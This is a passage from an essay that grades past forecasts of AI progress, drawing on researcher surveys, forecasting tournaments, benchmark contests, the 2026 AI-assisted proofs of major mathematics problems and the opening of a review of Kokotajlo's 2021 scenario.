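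If the wait kept shrinking at the same average rate, about 3.4 years per year, the remaining 18 years would run out in a little over five years, in the spring of 2030. So anyone who looked at the surveys at the end of 2024 and was confident that the drift would continue should have forecast a date close to 2030 rather than 2042.

But it's not clear that anyone had good reason to be confident. The average rate is misleading, because the date hardly moved for six years, then jumped by 12 or 13 years in one, then moved by five. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A forecaster who uses all the evidence can still be badly surprised, and one large surprise can change many forecasts in the same direction at once. The errors of thousands of researchers are then more like one shared error, because almost nobody expected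 language models to get so good so fast.

This is a fair defense of the jump. It is less convincing for the five-year move that followed, because by the end of 2023 everyone knew about language models and should already have allowed for further progress. Either 2024 brought another surprise or the researchers had not moved far enough the first time. Three moves are too few to tell which, since all three would be toward earlier dates one time in eight even if each was equally likely to go either way. The respondents also changed from round to round, so the surveys don't follow one group updating its views.

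The Metaculus crowd's record shows the danger of assuming that a forecast will keep moving in the same direction. After the crowd's date fell from 2049 to 2037, a bet that it would fall further would have won. The same bet would have lost when the date stood at April 2030, because by October 2025 the crowd had pushed it back three years.

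## Tournaments on benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasting contests, unlike surveys of researchers, pay people for accuracy, and they often ask about events only a year or two ahead, while many of the dates given in surveys are decades away. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest about AI on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

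The two benchmarks that turned out to matter most were MATH and MMLU. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had released, contains problems from school mathematics contests. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, from high-school to professional level. In the first year, AI improved much faster on MATH than the forecasters expected, as Steinhardt told a workshop in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

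| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges they were 90% sure of, and the results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside them. The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, and AI nearly reached that score three years early. Barnett's Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025.

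The exact size of the first-year error on MATH means little, because it depended on a single day. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the questions resolved. If Google had waited until July 1, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters were wrong to treat a score of 50% as practically impossible within the year, regardless of when Google published.

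Low pay may have contributed, since the prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. They had no such limit and still gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50% by 2026.

### The second year

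Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022 and compared them with the results a year later. By then the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranked the Metaculus crowd first and Steinhardt a close second, followed by the AI experts in another tournament, the superforecasters in that tournament, and the Hypermind forecasters.

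This ranking is shaky because it covers only two benchmarks and Steinhardt was both judge and contestant. Hypermind did well on MATH that year and came last only because of its MMLU forecasts. The other tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could only compare its forecasts with what Metaculus users by then expected for 2024.

Hypermind's mistake on MMLU looks avoidable. In July 2022 its median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give about 74%. Some insiders also knew the result while outsiders were still forecasting it. One participant later commented on Steinhardt's post that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

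Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check it against what happened. He had listed possible improvements on MATH and thought they might easily add 14 points. The actual gain was about 19 points, mostly from sources on his list, though he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Identifying most of the sources is better evidence of understanding than a single accurate forecast.

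### A gold medal by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six hard problems over two days. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, and they looked for a forecast on which they disagreed. They mostly agreed about the near future, but one of their few differences was over whether an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. The Metaculus forecast for a similar challenge was also about 8%.

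Christiano had looked up past problems and medal thresholds before settling on 8%. He thought that the hardest problems, which often require a new idea, would remain very difficult for machines. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one in any of the four years. He considered gold more likely because a contestant can sometimes win it with four problems out of six, and in some years several problems suit a computer. Yudkowsky had done less research and said he would need to look into the question before going higher than 16%.

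Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad in mid-July, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet reached the gold-medal standard and raised the possibility that one would that year. Within days, OpenAI and Google had both announced scores of 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, according to Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano confirmed that the forecast had resolved against him. He had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, and the 2025 result did not contradict this, since the hardest problem is usually the sixth.

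Yudkowsky's forecast had a Brier penalty of 0.71, better than Christiano's 0.85 but much worse than the 0.25 he would have received for a forecast of 50%. Both men had expected AI not to win a gold medal, Christiano with 92% probability and Yudkowsky with 84%. Christiano had agreed to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if AI won, because Yudkowsky had called that outcome twice as likely. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for failure were so close. He added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable for observers not to change their minds much.

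Christiano also wrote in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Forecasters who publish numbers like these can't easily explain away a miss.

Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's result in a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). He recalled that in 2021 Steinhardt, then his doctoral adviser, had asked him to forecast the best MATH score in July 2025. Wei said 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

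### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The other tournament in Steinhardt's ranking, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), was mainly about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, who answered up to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

The participants first made forecasts alone, then debated and revised them in teams. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), the institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that would take decades to settle, it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

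By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions. (QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
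|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which would have given them an average penalty of 0.25. If we treat each figure as a single forecast, the superforecasters' average penalty was about 0.82 and the experts' was about 0.58. The four misses probably count as only one or two mistakes, since all of these results came from language models improving faster than people expected. The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's number and the Metaculus crowd's, so it seems to have been a common view among people who followed the subject.

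The superforecasters did poorly partly because they hadn't kept up with the news. In the first stage they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't noticed Minerva, which had just reached 50%. They later raised their forecasts, though not by enough, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

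### Equal accuracy, for different reasons

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of the questions weren't about AI, so the experts' advantage on that subject had little effect on the overall result.

The AI experts may have known more about AI than the superforecasters did, but the climate questions suggest they may also just have been more optimistic about their own field, like the AGI researchers in the older collections of predictions. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year were 0.32 million tons for superforecasters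 and 0.60 million for experts, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Four related questions are not enough to separate knowledge from optimism.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the algorithm that predicted no change, but not the one that extended the trend.

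These baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) explains why such a record can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. It will take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then someone who says 0% every year will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Even when the catastrophe comes, the Brier score barely favors the forecaster who was right about the risk. After 49 years without a catastrophe and one with it, the penalties add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1 for the one who said 0%.

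Sempere also worries that short questions teach forecasters that "things will change more slowly than you think", a rule that is useful over a few months but may be a bad one over ten years. People who have absorbed it may not remember where it came from. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitics, where the rule works well. This could explain why their forecasts were too low on all four AI questions, although the experts' forecasts were too low as well.

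### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The institute had hoped to use the early questions to learn whose later forecasts to trust. Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, while the nine AI experts who answered gave 2046. The definition of such a system resembles the Metaculus one, but with an old Atari game in place of the robot. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered.

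Accuracy on the resolved short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. This evidence is limited because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and many participants had similar scores. Still, neither the people who expected disaster nor those who didn't can yet use the tournament to claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of argument, even with rewards for being persuasive. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive grew closer together, while the AI experts' estimates spread further apart. The superforecasters' agreement was therefore partly a product of the tournament, and it is little evidence that 2060 is right.

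Many participants didn't seem to have a settled view on when AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, which is nearly the same deadline. The superforecasters' median probability for AGI by 2070 was 13%, under a definition that required AI to substitute cheaply for all human labor or to transform the economy just as deeply.

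### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the year ahead. The 421 respondents were self-selected and came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

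Their medians were much closer to events than the tournament's had been, at least on benchmarks.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
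| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code given to the AI gets a score of 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. The outcome of 1.13 may be too low because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks.

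About a third of the respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. The ranges did so about 81% of the time across the five benchmarks, which is excellent calibration, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench partly because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. They made a similar mistake about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. A parallel question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April.

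### Why the 2025 benchmark forecasts were closer

The AI Digest respondents forecast one year ahead, while the XPT participants forecast two or three years ahead. A shorter range surely helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt's first contest covered only ten months and its MATH forecast was the worst of all.

Familiarity with AI probably helped too, since the experts in the XPT did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions. But Wei was still wrong, and so were Steinhardt and the colleagues he talked to in 2021, who had expected even less progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did. A researcher at Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, predicted in May 2025 that scores on it would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and the survey's median was much closer to the actual result.

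The best explanation seems to be that forecasters in 2025 had a visible trend to extend. In 2021 the best AI systems could solve few of the problems in MATH, and few people had tried. Christiano likewise saw practically no trend to extrapolate for the Olympiad. By the end of 2024 forecasters had watched AI improve on one benchmark after another, and several argued that scores usually rise quickly once they are no longer near the bottom.

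The FrontierMath question comes close to an experiment on this, because people answered it over practically the same period, some before OpenAI announced its o3 model and some after. The model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median afterwards was much closer, at about 10% too high. The overall median of 40% looks more accurate than it should because it mixes two sets of forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions.

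Minerva and o3 each suddenly raised a benchmark score from almost nothing to a respectable level. Forecasters missed both jumps, which were the part of the progress that most resembled a breakthrough, but predicted what came next fairly well. Paying forecasters or choosing them for past accuracy made little difference.

The AI Digest respondents chose to take part, which may also have made them look good, since people who expect fast progress will do well in any fast year. But those who expected HLMI by 2030 did very slightly worse at forecasting the benchmarks than those who expected it later, by a margin that could easily be chance. They had tended to predict higher scores, which was no advantage in a year when the median forecast was already about right.

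Someone can also expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that HLMI is far away. Epoch AI cites the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades off. They disagree largely about how much benchmark scores mean, so a year of good benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right.

The revenue forecast was too low even though there was a trend to extrapolate. This was partly because the survey's starting value used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent had applied the same growth to that total, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in the year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.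 The respondents expected AI to advance very fast but still underestimated how much customers would pay for it, which counts against the view that only capabilities arrive earlier than forecast.

Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421. Reviewing her own forecasts, she found that they had been somewhat too high on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which she had put at $17 billion. She then forecast several things that AI would still be unable to do at the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

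## The mathematics results of 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecast about mathematics failed well before the end of 2026. By September, an AI system had solved one of the most famous open problems in the subject. Mathematics is a good field for checking forecasts of breakthroughs because a proof appears on a definite day and software can verify it.

### What AI proved

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, judged that AI models could handle problems at about contest level. Alberto (2026) notes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this assessment was out of date by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

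The most famous results came from September onwards. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Another is whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8 OpenAI published a proof that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward under a smooth force, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite. A second OpenAI model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Quanta Magazine reported the result the same day in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

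On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day.

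These were the best-known of many results. Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September, and djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, sees no precedent for this in the history of science.

### Forecasts of a Millennium problem

When AI Impacts asked AI researchers about this kind of result in December 2024, their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium ones in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2023 the researchers had expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, so their date moved slightly later while AI was getting better at mathematics.

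A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of a solution by 2026. If the chance is the same each year until the problem is solved, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but the researchers' other answers suggest that they hadn't thought this one through. They gave 2042 as the date for HLMI, machines that do every task better than people, so they expected such machines to exist for twelve years before AI solved a famous open problem. That is strange, though not strictly a contradiction, since human mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem themselves.

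The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched a more careful exercise in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts made up of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. The institute surveys the same people every month, so it can see whether individuals change their minds, which isn't possible with the AI Impacts surveys.

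In its second survey, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggested that this question might be harder than the others. The superforecaster replied that it hadn't felt harder, but that only the accuracy of people's forecasts would show whether it was.

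Two people gave probabilities with much nearer deadlines. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast as false.

| Forecaster | Chance given | Deadline | Brier penalty |
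|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, median | 50% | About 2054 | 0.25 |
| LEAP, median expert | 60% | 2040 | 0.16 |
| Todd | 7% | December 2027 | 0.86 |
| McLau | 60% | End of 2025 | 0.36 |

The LEAP experts have the lowest penalty, but mostly because they were answering an easier question. Someone who read their "60% by 2040" in 2025 would not have prepared for a proof the following September. McLau's forecast failed, but he missed by only eight months, and a reader who believed him would have been better prepared than one who believed the panel. His near miss doesn't make him a good forecaster, because somebody will be close when many people name dates, and he would have sounded just as confident if the proof had come in 2040.

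The wording of these questions also affects when they resolve. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A question about when AI would *win* a Millennium prize might not resolve for years, although the proofs already exist.

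### Schmidt, Marcus and the mathematicians

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is one of the few people Todd credits with predicting the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right about the direction of events, but nobody can give his forecast a Brier score from Todd's account, which includes no deadline, no probability and no statement of what AI would have to prove.

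Marcus gave no number either, but "pure fantasy" almost certainly meant a probability near zero. If he had said only that he doubted Schmidt's prediction, or that it would take longer than Schmidt thought, the exchange would have hurt his record much less. It is fair evidence against his judgment of how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but weak evidence about his views on AI's reliability, where his case is stronger.

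In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, predicted that computers would completely revolutionize research in pure mathematics "during the next century". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes the passage, in which Gowers also expected a short golden age when computers would do the boring parts. He was right about the direction, but a hundred-year window is too wide to help someone choose a career.

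Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, came closer. In December 2025 he said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within the next few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures at once and might solve a few high-profile ones. Ten months later OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Tao had described the method and roughly the scale of the attempt. Of all these forecasts, his gave the best idea of what would happen, although "the next few years" is loose and he attached no probability to it.

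Even the people who found the Navier–Stokes proof had not expected it. OpenAI began training the model on August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all those still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first one started. An outsider with full access to OpenAI in mid-August could not have tested the model, because it did not exist yet.

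The rumor was also wrong. OpenAI later learned that it was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who at that point had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, not Navier–Stokes itself. The exact date of the breakthrough therefore depended partly on a false rumor, much as the date of the first reactor depended on a slow committee. No model of AI progress could have included that, but a forecaster didn't need the exact week, because somebody would probably have tried the problem within months with an AI this capable.

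The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with more warning, but it still astonished at least one specialist. On October 6 OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regard as a step toward the full one. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called that result a colossal shock that he had never expected to see in his lifetime. Six weeks later he described the full proof as "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

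### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd's account of his own mistakes is useful because he had written down numbers, including some for FrontierMath. FrontierMath problems might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and software can check the answers. When Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, he forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The median LEAP expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The actual best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

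Not all forecasts for this benchmark were too low. Eight months before Todd's forecast, the median respondent to AI Digest's survey correctly predicted a score of about 40% for the end of 2025. Todd predicted a lower score for the end of 2026, even though he thought of himself as someone who expected fast progress.

He gives two technical reasons. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or the older, slower trend would return, and Todd often chose a number about halfway between the two. That may be the best choice if a forecaster has to give a single number, but when there are two distinct possibilities, the middle may be a value that neither of them makes likely. The forecaster should then give a range wide enough to include both and say how likely each one is.

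Todd's second mistake was to think about gains in percentage points. He came to see that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. That works near the bottom of the scale but not near the top, since a score can't double from 60%. A common way to handle both ends is to use odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed:

$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

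Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, so the odds rose about 34-fold, from 0.02 to 0.69. If the score had kept gaining percentage points at the same rate, it would have reached about 70% nine months later. If the odds had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached about 90%, much closer to the actual 94%. This calculation is easy to make in hindsight, and two data points are a weak basis for a forecast. Still, it shows that progress measured in odds was not much faster in 2026 than in 2025, even though it looked much faster in percentage points. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

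The third reason is that Todd, like many mathematicians, had assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, so even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath might not have helped. In March 2026 Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Armstrong and Sotala had used the same problem in 2012 as their example of progress that comes from insight, which nobody knows how to forecast.

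The gap was narrower than expected, but it has not disappeared. OpenAI's agents solved about 9% of the 4,000 open problems in the October release, far below 94%. That figure doesn't reflect the most effort possible, since most problems got a single prompt and the average solution took about three hours' worth of computing, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also hasn't said which problems the agents failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how those differed from the solved ones. But even a low success rate can produce breakthroughs when a system can try thousands of problems. Nine percent of 4,000 is about 360 results, and a few of those will be famous. A breakthrough therefore doesn't require AI to be *reliable* at original mathematics, which is what some forecasters asked about.

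Some of these problems may also have needed less originality than people thought. Keating found that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas that mathematicians had already toyed with but not combined. The full Riemann proof struck him, at first glance, as completely different, and it will take time to find out what is new in it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, tiered by how significant a solution would be. Forecasters can now predict discoveries by following a trend in discoveries, instead of guessing how exam scores translate into them.

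### LEAP's other early results

LEAP's forecasts of programming ability also fell behind quickly. In a survey that ended on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd had forecast 23% for 2026. He gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, presumably from a different set of problems.

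This miss is less significant than it sounds. One reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The benchmark's problems also change over time. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more even if AI does worse on later sets, so a single easy or lucky set can settle a forecast permanently.

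METR's time horizon is a better test, though its measurements are noisy too. In a LEAP survey that opened on April 20, the median expert forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The forecast covered a little over eight months, but AI had made most of the expected gain within three weeks. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

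Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

All these early misses were too low, partly because a benchmark forecast for 2030 can be proved too low before that year, but not too high. Forecasts about robots or drug discovery may still prove too high. Todd's review of his own record is also limited, because it covers only five forecasts. He counts three within his stated ranges and two that were too slow.

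### When the panel votes on the outcome

Some LEAP questions have no benchmark or proof to settle them, so the institute asks people to predict what the panel will say. In one case, it describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asks what share of panelists will then choose each description as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities. Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute agreed and changed its wording in December 2025.

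Critics also complained that the "slow" description was already ambitious. It includes AI that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panelists who expected less than that had no lower option. One of the paper's authors replied that these panelists could still choose "slow" as the best match. That is true, but it means "slow" could be the answer of someone who expects a lot of progress or someone who expects almost none.

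The panel's AGI date has a similar basis. In spring 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

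The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the typical expert's overall median is nearer 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. It is much later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work. The difference may come partly from the panel vote, since AGI could exist for some time before most experts agreed that it did.

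The panel gave those answers before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. People disagree about how much the proofs should change forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI says he may be right, but suggests that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

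## Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has twice forecast several years of AI progress, whereas most forecasts about AI and mathematics concerned a single event. People who think someone can predict when breakthroughs will come often cite him as proof. His first scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), came out in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in 2024. His second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025.

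### The 2021 scenario, year by year

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote one of 2023 as if the first had happened, and continued this way through 2026. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly. If a story makes 35 independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is $0.7^{35}$, or about one in 260,000. So it makes more sense to grade the claims one by one than to ask whether the whole story came true.

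In the story, companies in 2022 turn large language models into chatbots that people enjoy and pay for, although intellectuals find them shallow. ChatGPT fits this well, though it arrived only in the last weeks of the year. Developers also begin to combine many calls to a model into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", an early description of today's agent frameworks. Another claim, "The hype is building", is too vague to be proven wrong.

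In Kokotajlo's story, the hype becomes "insane" in 2023, most new AI apps don't work yet, and the biggest models earn back their training costs within about a year. Collier (2026) points out in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion at the end of 2023, and that few people in 2021 had expected anything like it. Self-driving cars "don't seem to be happening anytime soon" in the story, but by 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco.

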